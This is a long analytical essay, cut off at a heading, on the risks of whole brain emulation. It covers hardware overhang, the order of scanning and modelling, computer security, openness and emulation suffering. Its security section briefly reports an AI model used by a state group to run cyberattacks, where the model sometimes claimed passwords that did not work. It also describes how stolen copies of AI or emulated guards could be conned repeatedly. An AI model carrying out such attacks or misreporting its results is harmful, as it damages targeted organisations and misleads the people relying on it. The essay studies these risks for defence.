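In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg looked at the years of research before the first emulation. Treaties and inspections apply later, to people who already have a dangerous technology or are close to it. Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether emulation has any predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They submitted the paper in July 2013, and the Artificial General Intelligence Society published it in April 2014.

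Eckersley and Sandberg worked through several scenarios. A member of the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm recommended the paper in the thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* and called one scenario, "The Attacker Always Wins", intriguing and disturbing.

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers make the advances needed for emulation. They thought emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects would build up gradually. They thought it might also be safer if people scanned brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They described this second prediction as weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Their other conclusions concern computer security and whether to do the research openly.

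Both ideas about the order of research had precedents. Sandberg and Shulman had worked on the link between timing and suddenness in 2010, and Hanson had argued that much depends on which of the necessary technologies matures last.

### Hardware that piles up while the software is missing

In October 2010 Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk about AI at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. Their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) started from the argument of several prominent AI researchers that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would probably write human-level AI within about two decades after that. On this argument, human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

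Critics usually attacked the middle step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it think. Sandberg summarised the pair's reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Better hardware had brought impressive gains in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought bigger ones. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This suggested to Sandberg that AI was held back by the need for rare insights, which a larger workforce can't speed up much. Ten thousand people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat a thousand working on it for ten.

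If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI appears when the largest project can only just afford to run it. Little computing power is left for more copies, and the number of AIs grows only as fast as people can make computers. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough, and when somebody has the missing insight, their project can immediately run a great many copies, or a few very fast ones. Hanson had described this danger, a hardware overhang, for emulations in 1994.

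Sandberg concluded that people should expect a gradual change if they think AI will come early and a sudden one if they think it will come late. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. A sudden transition seemed dangerous to him because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever moved first would gain so much that projects would be tempted to neglect safety.

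An overhang also speeds up the change once it has begun because, as Shulman had argued in 2008, a project with more hardware gains more from each software improvement. Salamon (2011) gave a similar reason for expecting rapid progress after the first human-level AI: if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by then to run AIs much faster than human brains.

De novo AI has since fitted neither case neatly. Hardware was a real obstacle to the large language models of the 2020s, because training them took enormous computing power. But running a trained model takes far less. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the chips that one emulation would occupy can run over a thousand copies of a leading model. A company that can only just afford to train an AI can therefore run thousands of copies of it as soon as training ends, so there is an overhang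 even without a delay in the software. Shulman and Sandberg's argument works better for emulation, because the person scanned has already learned what she knows and the project needs hardware only to run her.

Sandberg noted in the 2010 post that overhang applies to emulations too, but he saw emulation as a possible way to avoid AI arriving late and suddenly. Nobody knew how to speed up the missing insights about AI, whereas more work on scanning and the relevant neuroscience could bring emulation forward. If the neuroscience stalled, emulation would have the same overhang. If it produced insights that led to AI, he thought this would probably be "a relatively good thing", because AI would then arrive while hardware was still scarce.

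A year later, the Singularity Institute's workshop counted the same spillover as a reason not to hurry emulation. The two judgements are about different periods. If brain-inspired AI arrives early, there are fewer years to prepare before the first such machine exists, but there may be more years between that machine and very powerful ones. Which period matters more depends on whether safety researchers can do useful work before they have a machine to study.

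### Hanson on what should be ready last

In November 2009, IBM researchers presented a simulation with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's brain has. It took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. The work was part of a programme in which DARPA, the American military research agency, was spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammal's brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) described a quarrel between two leading scientists over whether the simulation was a fraud.

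In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson accepted that the simulation was big news, but argued that DARPA was "funding exactly the wrong research", because it seemed to be improving computers more than cell models. An emulation needs computing power, a scan and cell models, and whichever matures last determines what the transition is like.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulations are expensive and take over jobs slowly as their cost falls. The price of computing falls fairly steadily, so people can see the change coming. The computer industry is also large and competitive, so one group is less likely to have the technology to itself.

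Scanning would probably advance gradually too, but few people work on it, so an unexpected investment could produce a surprise. It would also become useful suddenly, because half a scanned brain is of little use, while one complete scan can produce billions or even trillions of copies of the same person. The team with the first scan might gain great power unless it had made agreements with other teams beforehand.

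Hanson thought cell modelling would be the worst technology to have arrive last. He expected its progress to be harder to predict, so a sudden burst of insight might let people use existing computers and scans to create a huge workforce of emulations. That could create large inequalities in wealth and military power between the competing teams and among the people who lost their jobs to emulations. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* he added that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse, or to a central power grab, during the transition.

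Hanson kept to this ranking when others forecast the order he feared. In *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), the physicist Steve Hsu expected computers to be powerful enough for emulation within 50 years but thought emulation itself might take much longer. Hanson commented that if Hsu meant cell models would be ready last, "that would imply a more disruptive transition".

Research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that models may indeed come last. According to the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, scientists have known the worm's wiring since at least 1986, and computers have been able to simulate a network that small for at least as long. Three projects from the 1990s and 2000s still failed to reach their goals. This is good evidence that modelling is slow, but not much evidence about whether it will end in a sudden burst, which Hanson's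 ranking also requires.

A comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion from 2014, gives a more general reason to expect a jump. Most technologies improve gradually because people design them gradually, but an emulation would copy a design that is already finished. The comment compares this to an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could improve their lock picks for years and gain no nanotechnology until the day the lock opens. Another participant answered that copying a brain in detail and borrowing ideas from it lie on a continuum, so some benefits would come earlier. The analogy also fits less well if computing power is the last requirement to be met, because hardly anyone could then afford to run the first emulations.

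### Twenty years or one day

The size of the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. A project with a fixed budget that can just afford one emulation now can afford

*N*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/2)

after *t* years. Ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024, so a thousandfold rise takes about 20 years. If cell models are the last thing to arrive, and they arrive 20 years after the hardware was good enough, the project has all 1,024 emulations on the first day.

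The table starts from the 2026 estimate that one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour in rented chips, or $350 million a year.

| Years after the budget first covers one emulation | Emulations if computing is last | Emulations if models come 20 years late | Cost of one emulation per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 | $1,250 |
| 16 | 256 | 0 | $156 |
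| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | $39 |

Both worlds have the same number of emulations in year 20. In the world where computing is the last technology to be ready, people have by then lived for two decades with emulations that cost too much to threaten many jobs. During that time, lawmakers can decide whether an emulation may own property or refuse to be copied, and psychologists can find out whether emulations stay sane. In the other world, people face all those questions at once, along with an emulated workforce that costs about as much per hour as a skilled human.

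The warning might begin even earlier. The economist James Miller described a very expensive first emulation in *Billion Dollar Bots*, a guest post from November 2008. A group with $300 million that needs only a thousand hours of computing to prove its success could rent off-peak machines worth about $3 billion. It could also run the emulation at a tenth of human speed, giving it about a hundred hours of experience. Each step cuts the computing power per dollar that the project needs tenfold, so together they cut it a hundredfold. If computing doubles every two years, the demonstration could come about 13 years before the same money could buy the hardware to run an emulation at full speed.

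Miller did not find this reassuring. He expected that once people knew cheap emulations were coming, governments would spend trillions on crash programmes and take large risks to win. The United States and China might both hurry even if both preferred to go slowly. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win. Either way, a gradual arrival also gives time to people who use it to compete, so Eckersley and Sandberg's claim that slower processors make emulation safer holds only if at least some of the extra years are spent on preparation.

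The 20 years of warning could also shrink. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested that computers improve partly because people make and use more of them, so a faster economy might improve them faster. But emulations speed up the economy only once they are cheap enough to employ widely. In the table this happens near the end, so most of the warning would remain. Having computing ready last makes the transition gradual only if the first emulations are very expensive. If the first emulation cost $400 an hour instead of $40,000, the price would fall to $40 in less than seven years.

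An overhang also doesn't have to grow forever. Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model assumed that the price of computing would eventually stop falling. If it stopped in 2040, a project that waited from 2050 to 2070 could run no more copies for the same money. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that such an early and permanent floor was "crazy implausible", particularly one that left artificial computing far more expensive than the brain. If Hanson is right, each delay in the neuroscience makes the shock larger, and the case for "sooner" is stronger than Sandberg's model implies.

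The same model produced an exception to the rule that later emulation arrives more suddenly. Late emulations in the model were more likely to have been delayed by a lack of computing power, for instance because they had to reproduce the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical activity. Such an emulation might first run in 2090 and still be slow and expensive. The size of the shock depends on how long sufficient hardware has existed before everything else is ready, and the date matters only because a later date usually means a longer gap.

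### How many different people?

Eckersley and Sandberg's prediction about scanning covers both who the first emulations are and how many there are. Suppose that scanning works in 2040 but nobody can turn a scan into a running mind until 2050. If laboratories scan 500 people before then, emulations of all 500 can start on the same day. A project able to run 1,024 emulations could run about two copies of each person. If scanning had come last, the project would have had 1,024 copies of one person.

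It might be a long time before a second person is scanned. In the 2008 Roadmap's scenario, a thousand microscopes take just under four years to photograph one brain. If no other facility exists, the first person's copies face no competition from other emulations for about that long. Hanson warned in *Bad Emulation Advance* that by the time anyone had scanned a second person, or a hundredth, copies of the first few might hold most of the jobs.

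A varied population seems safer because five hundred people are unlikely to share one person's grudge or hidden illness, or the same scanning defect. They are also less likely to agree on seizing power.

But more scans don't guarantee more variety, because whoever owns the computers decides which scans to run. In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Shulman imagined a first project that copies a few experts with a common ideology to get millions of workers "with initially exactly shared aims". Hanson answered that a firm seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. A government with 500 archived scans could do as Shulman described and leave 499 of them unused.

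The market might have a similar effect, since Hanson expected copies of a few hundred people to fill most jobs. In a comment under *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, he said he expected enough early scans to fill an economy, even though scanning would destroy the original brains. On this view, the number of people scanned in advance mainly affects the first months or years, which still matters if somebody can use that time to take control.

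Practical obstacles also support Eckersley and Sandberg's judgment that this prediction is the weaker one. Few people would pay the enormous cost of a human scan for a file that nobody can run. People who scan before they understand the brain may also record the wrong things. If the models later need some chemical detail that the microscopes missed, the first 500 scans will be useless, and nobody will be able to repeat them because the scanning destroyed the tissue.

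### Scan first or model first?

Hanson most wanted to speed up cell modelling, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg saw a possible benefit in having scans before the brain is fully understood. Whether their advice conflicts depends on which technology is developed last.

| Last to be ready | Spare hardware on the first day | Different people available at the start | Hanson's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
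| Computing power | Little or none | Everyone scanned so far | Least disruptive |
| Scanning | Possibly a great deal | One, then a few | In between |
| Cell models | Possibly a great deal | Everyone scanned so far | Most disruptive |

If computing power is the last technology to mature, there is no conflict. Scans and models are already available, the change is gradual, and the first emulations can be copies of many different people. Whether scanning or modelling matured first makes little difference by then.

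The advice conflicts if hardware is already plentiful, because either scanning or modelling then has to come last. The choice is between more warning and more variety. Hanson prefers to finish with scanning, assuming that it advances steadily and modelling by leaps, and he accepts a start with very few people. Eckersley and Sandberg give more weight to the size of the starting population. Their prediction holds only if people collect scans while they wait for the models, and if the models' sudden arrival doesn't do more harm than the larger population prevents.

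Hanson's argument about warning looks somewhat stronger. A thousand microscopes working for four years would be hard to hide, and other governments would know roughly when the first scan would be complete. A breakthrough in modelling could happen in one laboratory and remain secret for months. By contrast, the owner of the scans can decline to use the benefit of the larger starting population.

However, finishing the models first would give companies more time to build neuromorphic AI, the outcome missing from Hanson's 2011 list, than scanning first would. One reader of *Bad Emulation Advance* asked why anybody with such a good model of how brains work would bother with scanning, since they could run the model without a scan and start with "a baby AI".

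Part of the conflict may also come from the word "understood", since an engineer can have excellent cell models without knowing how the brain plans or reasons. Sandberg later discussed this with Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. If they are right, researchers could follow both pieces of advice by developing scans and cell models faster than theories of the whole brain. Even then, the cell models would include learning rules that an AI company could use.

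### "Sooner" after the growth of computing

If scans and models had been ready when Eckersley and Sandberg wrote their paper, computing would have been the last technology to mature. IBM's Sequoia, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, could do about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The 20,000 H100 chips that a human emulation might need can do about 67 times as many, so Sequoia would have run one person at less than a sixtieth of normal speed. There were also few machines like it.

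By 2026 a large AI company could afford the chips for an emulation that tracks individual neurons, but nobody has a human scan or adequate cell models. So at that level of detail, the order that Hanson considered safest is no longer possible. The overhang is still small, because the forecast world stock of AI chips for the end of 2026 would run only about 2,000 emulations, each extremely expensive.

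*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two years until 2045, and the world spends no more on chips than it does now, the world's chips would by then run about 1.4 million emulations at around $55 an hour each. If emulation arrived a decade later, they would run about 46 million. Spending on chips will probably grow, so both counts may be too low.

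The answer depends heavily on how much detail an emulation requires. One that has to track the electrical state of each part of a neuron needs about a thousand times as much processing as a simpler one. The computing stock of 2045 would then run about 1,400 emulations, at about $55,000 an hour each. Computing power might still be the last requirement to be met, in which case emulation would begin as gradually as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped. Their claim that sooner is safer therefore still holds for the simpler kind of emulation, but there is much less need to hurry with the more detailed kind.

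One way to keep the overhang small is to speed up brain science, but this brings emulation closer and leaves less time to prepare, as participants in the 2011 workshop feared. The other is to slow the improvement of computers, which would reduce the shock without bringing emulation closer. Hanson weakly favoured slowing computers. Sandberg had raised the idea in his 2010 post and asked who would want to slow down Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. Support would be even harder to find now that so much money is going into chips for AI.

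The arrival of capable de novo AI changes the argument more than the growth in computing does. The gradual scenario was attractive because it gave human workers and governments time to adjust to cheap artificial labour, but they are already having to adjust to AI. According to the 2026 essay, emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, chip owners would have little reason to run emulations in 2045, and even a large overhang would cause only a small economic shock. An overhang could still matter to a government that wanted millions of loyal human minds, though AI might be cheaper for that purpose too.

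The presence of AI could also make the first emulations less safe. In the fictional history of Orion's Arm, computing power and non-human AI arrive long before brain scanning, which is the order events have followed so far. The forum member who recommended Eckersley and Sandberg's paper pointed out that this order might make its uncomfortable conclusions worse, because a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an emulated person easily.

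## Eckersley and Sandberg on computer security and openness

To hack or enslave an emulated person, an attacker has to gain control of the computer she runs on. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore argued that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders win contests in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in CPU cycles (processor time), but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles were easy to steal.

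Eckersley's work gave him reason to think about the defenders' side. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that interviewed him several times about AI, reported in *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) that he led a team of about ten people at the Electronic Frontier Foundation whose free encryption and privacy software had millions of users.

### Stolen processors as stolen labour

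Criminals who take over a thousand office computers can already use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency, but they make very little money from each one. Emulation would make stolen computers much more valuable, because a thief could load them with copies of an engineer, a drone pilot or a skilled burglar. If Hanson's contract lawyer had been running on the stolen computers, the thief could kill her by deleting her and then run somebody else on the undamaged hardware.

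Theft pays if

*V* × *T* > *C*

where *V* is the value of an hour of the stolen computing, *T* is the number of hours before the owner takes it back, and *C* is the cost of the attack, including the expected punishment. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour for one emulation, a week of stolen computing is worth about $6.7 million. Owners don't need perfect security to enforce their rights, any more than householders do. They only have to make break-ins expensive or end them quickly.

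A thief can also copy the lawyer and leave the original running, in which case nothing is missing and nobody can recall the copy. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* quotes a writer named Seel, who compared an uploaded mind to money in a bank, since both are electronic records that people trust institutions to protect. The comparison understates the risk, because a bank customer can see that money has gone, and the bank can sometimes reverse the payment.

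The gains from conquest would also be easier to exploit than they are today. A billionaire who is a poor leader will probably fail to build a successful organisation. Eckersley pointed out that an emulation could immediately turn extra resources into copies of itself. The copies would share a goal and need less management, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity. Hanson's doubts about how well large groups of copies would coordinate apply here too, but a group could break into computers without being very well coordinated.

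### A world in which the attacker always wins

A simple model shows why the balance between attack and defence matters so much. Let *x* be the share of the world's computing that an attacker holds, *a* the rate at which each captured computer helps capture others, and *d* the rate at which owners recover their machines. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x* × (1 − *x*) − *d* × *x*

If *d* is larger than *a*, the attack dies out. If *a* is larger, the attacker's share grows and levels off at 1 − *d*/*a*. With *a* at 0.5 a day and *d* at 0.4, that is 20 per cent. If *d* is zero, the share approaches 100 per cent. A modest change in the quality of defence can therefore determine whether an attacker gains a small share or almost everything.

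One scenario in Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, "The Attacker Always Wins", corresponds to a *d* near zero in the model. Suppose an attacker starts with enough chips to run one emulation in a world with enough to run 2,000, roughly the forecast for the end of 2026. If its holdings double every day at first, it has half the world's computing after about 11 days. A group that grows by theft takes every computer from somebody else, whereas emulations who buy their computers can all grow together as factories make more.

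The people who own those computers would know this. In the May 2015 interview, Eckersley said that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might have incentives to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate in unexpected ways. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins nine times in ten, that survival is worth 1 whether it comes through peace or victory, and that defeat is worth nothing. A group that strikes gets 0.9 on average. If it waits, and *q* is the probability that its rival strikes, it gets

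(1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q*

which is less than 0.9 once *q* is above one in nine. For a citizen in Shulman's nuclear example who could gain only survival, the threshold was 90 per cent. If defences were good enough that the first strike won only half the time, waiting would be at least as good even if an attack were certain.

Fast emulations would make such a crisis harder to stop. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience about six weeks in an hour, leaving human leaders little chance to negotiate. Those leaders might also mistake a rival's defensive preparations for an attack.

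Hardware would slow this down considerably in the early years. If an emulation needs about 20,000 closely linked chips, an attacker can't run one on scattered, hijacked home computers. The attacker has to capture a large part of a data centre, and the owner can send someone to cut the power. The 11-day conquest becomes more plausible if emulations can run on ordinary machines, or if attackers can stay hidden until they control many data centres.

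### Could anyone secure the computers?

Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to arguments that the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but their conclusion was tentative. Eckersley later sided with researchers who thought that truly secure systems would require rebuilding hardware from the ground up, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015).

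One problem is side channels. A chip's running time, power use and radio emissions vary with the work it does, so an attacker who measures them can learn secrets without breaking any code. Engineers accept some of this leakage because removing it would make chips less efficient. Computers also contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to withstand modern attacks. Eckersley cited the baseband chip in a mobile phone, which had well-documented flaws that let attackers take control of the phone remotely. He knew of no credible plan to make a secure one.

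Emulations would search for such flaws, for defenders as well as attackers. This could help defenders even though they have to close every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone attacks.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected flaws that only the attacker knows | Chance that there is at least one |
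|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better searching for flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later, when almost none are left to find. Many emulated security experts might therefore make computers safer in the end, after a dangerous period. The table leaves out new flaws, which programmers add whenever they change the software, and flaws in chips, which owners may be unable to repair without replacing the hardware. It also assumes that attackers and defenders put in equal effort, though a wealthy data centre could search much harder than a thief, while a small firm could not.

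The size of an emulation gives defenders another advantage, because stealing one over a network would be much harder to hide than stealing a password. Schons estimates that an emulation would need one to three petabytes of memory. Copying that much data over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take between 22 hours and almost three days. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one gigabit per second, which is still far more than an emulated lawyer would need to talk to her clients, copying would take between three and nine months. Compression would shorten these times, and a corrupt employee could carry the data out on drives.

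In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), Eckersley and his colleague Gillula were more pessimistic about protecting AI programs from theft. They thought the most important factor was how freely a program communicates with the internet. If it communicates freely, theft is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to prevent. Limiting the kinds of information it can send makes protection slightly easier. Disconnecting it completely helps more, but the most resourceful thieves are still hard to stop. An emulated lawyer has to communicate to work, so complete disconnection could protect only an archived scan or a research team able to work in isolation.

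They also discussed special chips that would stop anyone copying a program elsewhere and raise an alarm at unusual patterns of data. The program could run much more slowly on any other hardware. But thieves could steal the chip design as well, and the notes describe the effort as "costly and potentially futile", though probably worth making for what the builders would learn. Such a chip would suit emulations quite well, because a stolen copy running at a hundredth of normal speed would be of little use as a soldier.

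The August 2015 notes also warn that AIs guarding computers might be vulnerable to an equivalent of the confidence tricks that hackers play on human employees. Emulated guards would be vulnerable to the original tricks, and copying makes the problem worse. A thief who steals one copy of a guard can try a thousand stories on her, restoring her saved state after each failure, until one works. That story may then work on every other copy. Eckersley thought it an open question whether uniform or varied defences are safer in general, because heavy investment can make a uniform system very hard to break into. Variety looks better for emulated guards because it stops a thief from rehearsing against all of them at once.

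### When openness helps

Eckersley and Sandberg thought that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity was deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards the first possibility, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

If computers are secure, the main danger is that one group gets emulation long before anyone else. Open research lets several groups start at about the same time, and outsiders can check the software for bugs and hidden commands. Anyone may download the program, but they still have to buy computers to run it. Eckersley made a similar point about AI in 2015, saying that private development at large companies risked concentrating power in a small group.

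Thieves need a data centre, emulation software and a scan to run an emulation. If computers are insecure, they can get these without buying anything, and open development makes the software free.

| | Open development | Secret development |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can be secured | Many groups start together and must pay for their computing | One group may gain a long lead |
| Computers cannot be secured | Anyone who can steal computers can fill them with emulations | The best thieves steal the software too |

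The last cell weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers who can break into almost any computer can also break into the one that holds the secret code. Secrecy would then keep emulation from ordinary criminals and weaker countries, but not from the most capable intelligence agencies, whose attacks would do the most damage. It might still be worthwhile, because the world is probably safer with fewer dangerous attackers.

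Another objection is that nobody can withdraw software after releasing it. Let *p* be the probability that computers can be secured, *B* the benefit of openness if they can, and *H* the harm if they can't. Openness beats permanent secrecy only if

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be three times the benefit, *p* has to be above 75 per cent. But a group can also wait to publish its code until people know more about security. This option makes immediate release harder to justify, unless waiting would lose most of the benefit by giving one group a decisive lead.

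Researchers could publish their methods for preserving and scanning brains early, release the complete emulation software only when they trust the computers, and never publish anyone's scan. This would keep much of the benefit of openness, because other groups would know roughly how to catch up, and a thief would still have no scan of a person to run. Whether to publish cell models is less clear, because they would help rival emulation projects but also give AI companies the material that participants in the 2011 workshop worried about.

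By 2016 Eckersley had a stricter condition for sharing AI programs openly. He thought people should do so only if they were assured that the programs would not be subject to strong evolutionary dynamics. Otherwise an aggressive AI might become dominant and reproduce rapidly. Gillula added that a program that runs only on proprietary hardware might therefore be less risky to share.

Emulations would have trouble meeting this condition. In the 2015 interview, Eckersley listed selection for aggressiveness and for reproducing as much as possible among their risks. Secure computers would stop the most aggressive emulations from stealing what they needed to grow, but the most prolific could still buy it. Eckersley noted that the prolific type might come to own everything without violence. An open and secure world would therefore still face the competition that Bostrom described in 2004.

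Open software would also let anyone experiment on altered copies. If the safe way to improve an emulation is to proceed slowly and watch for changes in its values, everyone with the technology has to hold back, which is easier to achieve with one heavily regulated owner than with ten thousand users. People who worry mainly about accidents therefore have a reason to prefer restricted access even if every computer is secure, while those who worry mainly about tyranny have a reason to prefer open access.

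### What the owner of the hardware can do

Secure processors protect their owner, who may not be the emulated lawyer. Without exploiting any security flaw, the company that runs her can slow her down, cut her off from her friends, or keep restarting her from a copy saved that morning until she agrees to a contract. Enforceable property rights protect an emulation only if she owns her hardware, or if the law limits what its owner may do to her. The philosopher Chomanski later examined these vulnerabilities and how institutions might address them.

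Encryption could give an emulation a little protection from the operator of her computer. Eckersley said in the May 2015 interview that it was technically feasible to build computers that keep data encrypted even while processing it, but that nobody did so because such systems are less convenient. Cloud companies usually encrypt data in transit and decrypt it for processing. An emulation on a fully encrypted computer could keep her thoughts private from the operator, but the operator could still turn her off. An operator who can exchange messages with her could also train an AI to imitate her and use the imitation to work out how to manipulate her.

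Governments don't need to hack a data centre in their own territory, because they can send the police, as Shulman expected them to. Property rights in processor time therefore depend on courts and armies as well as software. The best computer security could also make a dictator's billion loyal copies harder to stop.

### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI was doing some of the work that Eckersley and Sandberg assign to emulated hackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers got into a small number of the targets, though Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. AI agents have since become an ordinary tool for attackers.

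Defenders have made progress with the same methods. In August 2016 DARPA held a hacking contest between computer programs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation worried beforehand that someone might turn a successful entry into malware. A later DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Its entrants found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

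These programs could search the code because it was open, and an attacker's program could have done the same. This puts both sides somewhere in the middle of the table of flaws, where better searching still leaves attackers with plenty of flaws to exploit. Old equipment increases the attackers' advantage, because owners are often slow to install fixes and some machines never get any.

Provably correct software offers a way out of the contest between attackers and defenders, since a proof can rule out whole classes of flaw at once. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a proof for Linux, with roughly 40 million lines, would take about 90,000 person-years. AI that writes computer-checked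 proofs should greatly reduce that labour. Even without such AI, a data centre for emulations could rely on a small proven core to keep its programs apart.

A proof covers only what is in its specification, and the original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that let one program read another's secrets through small differences in timing. Eckersley had warned about this kind of weakness in 2015, and correct software alone would not have prevented it.

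The evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage on the computers people use now, but that defenders may do better on computers designed for security from the start. Emulations would need such computers, and their data centres would be few, new and expensive enough to justify the effort. That supports publishing emulation research now but withholding complete emulation software until secure computers exist. Engineers have time to build them, since the first human emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s. But Eckersley observed in 2015 that AI researchers had incentives to be first rather than secure, and a company racing to run the first emulation would probably use whatever chips it already had.

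## Suffering of animal and imperfect human emulations

Secure computers would protect emulations from theft, but not from harm by the researchers who make them. Researchers will probably have to practise on flies and mice before they can emulate a healthy human, and the first human emulations are likely to have faults that researchers can find only by running them. If emulations can feel, some of these early ones may suffer badly. This would happen years before any emulated researcher could help make AI safe, and the safety benefits might never arrive.

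The 2008 Roadmap had left ethics to later workshops. Sandberg spoke about the ethics of whole brain emulation to an online workshop on 5 June 2010 (Future of Humanity Institute, *Invited talk on ethics of whole brain emulation*, 2015). His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) examined how the ethical problems should affect policy for the field. He told a reporter for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he had once switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he crushed by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

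### The principle of analogy

Sandberg expected people to go on disagreeing about whether software can suffer, and saw no easy way to prove it. Under his "principle of analogy", people should meanwhile assume that an emulation may be able to feel and think whatever the original could, and should "treat it correspondingly", in the wording quoted by BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* In the version quoted by Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an emulation should get the same treatment as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence".

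The principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat an emulated mouse worse than a real one, without assuming that emulations are conscious. Doubt about whether the emulation can suffer doesn't reduce its protection, so an emulated mouse with a 10 per cent chance of feeling pain is protected as fully as a real mouse.

Sandberg gave Ars Technica examples of what might count as contrary evidence. If an emulation's electrical activity looks nothing like a living animal's, the emulation isn't close to the original. If the activity looks like an epileptic seizure, the emulation is probably not conscious either, but he found that case more worrying because the emulation is getting closer to a real brain.

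Because the principle only requires treating emulations consistently with the original animals, any mistake in how people treat those animals carries over to the emulations. The principle is also hard to apply when there is no single original, as with a generic emulation or a copy that engineers have altered many times. The nearest biological equivalent of such an emulation might be an adult with an unknown brain disorder.

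### Pain in virtual animals

A scientist who pinches a laboratory rat's tail for no good reason breaks the rules on animal research. Sandberg asked whether it would be just as bad to put on virtual-reality gloves and pinch the tail of a simulated rat. His principle implies that it would be if the simulation is a faithful emulation, unless there is evidence that it feels nothing.

*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, reports that he called on modellers to guard against suffering in their software, though he did not want to stop the research. People who know enough to emulate a rat may also know enough to leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which would work better than any drug. But animals also suffer from fear and boredom, and Sandberg worried about monotonous virtual surroundings. Removing pain also makes the emulation less faithful, so it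 would be useless for testing a new painkiller and might mislead researchers about other things.

Emulated animals might eventually replace real ones in laboratories. In a 2013 talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg pointed out that researchers would probably have to experiment on real animals to make the emulations accurate enough. Because emulations are easy to copy, laboratories might also run so many that expected suffering increases. Suppose that an emulated mouse has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and a real mouse certainly is. Replacing each real mouse with one emulation would cut the expected suffering by 90 per cent, but replacing each with 20 would double it.

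Existing rules on animal experiments offer a model for limiting this suffering. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every British project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, needs a licence, and applicants must weigh the harms against the benefits. Researchers must also follow the "three Rs": replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause less harm. A law about living animals doesn't obviously cover a running program, so applying Sandberg's principle would probably take new legislation.

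### Volunteers and damaged copies

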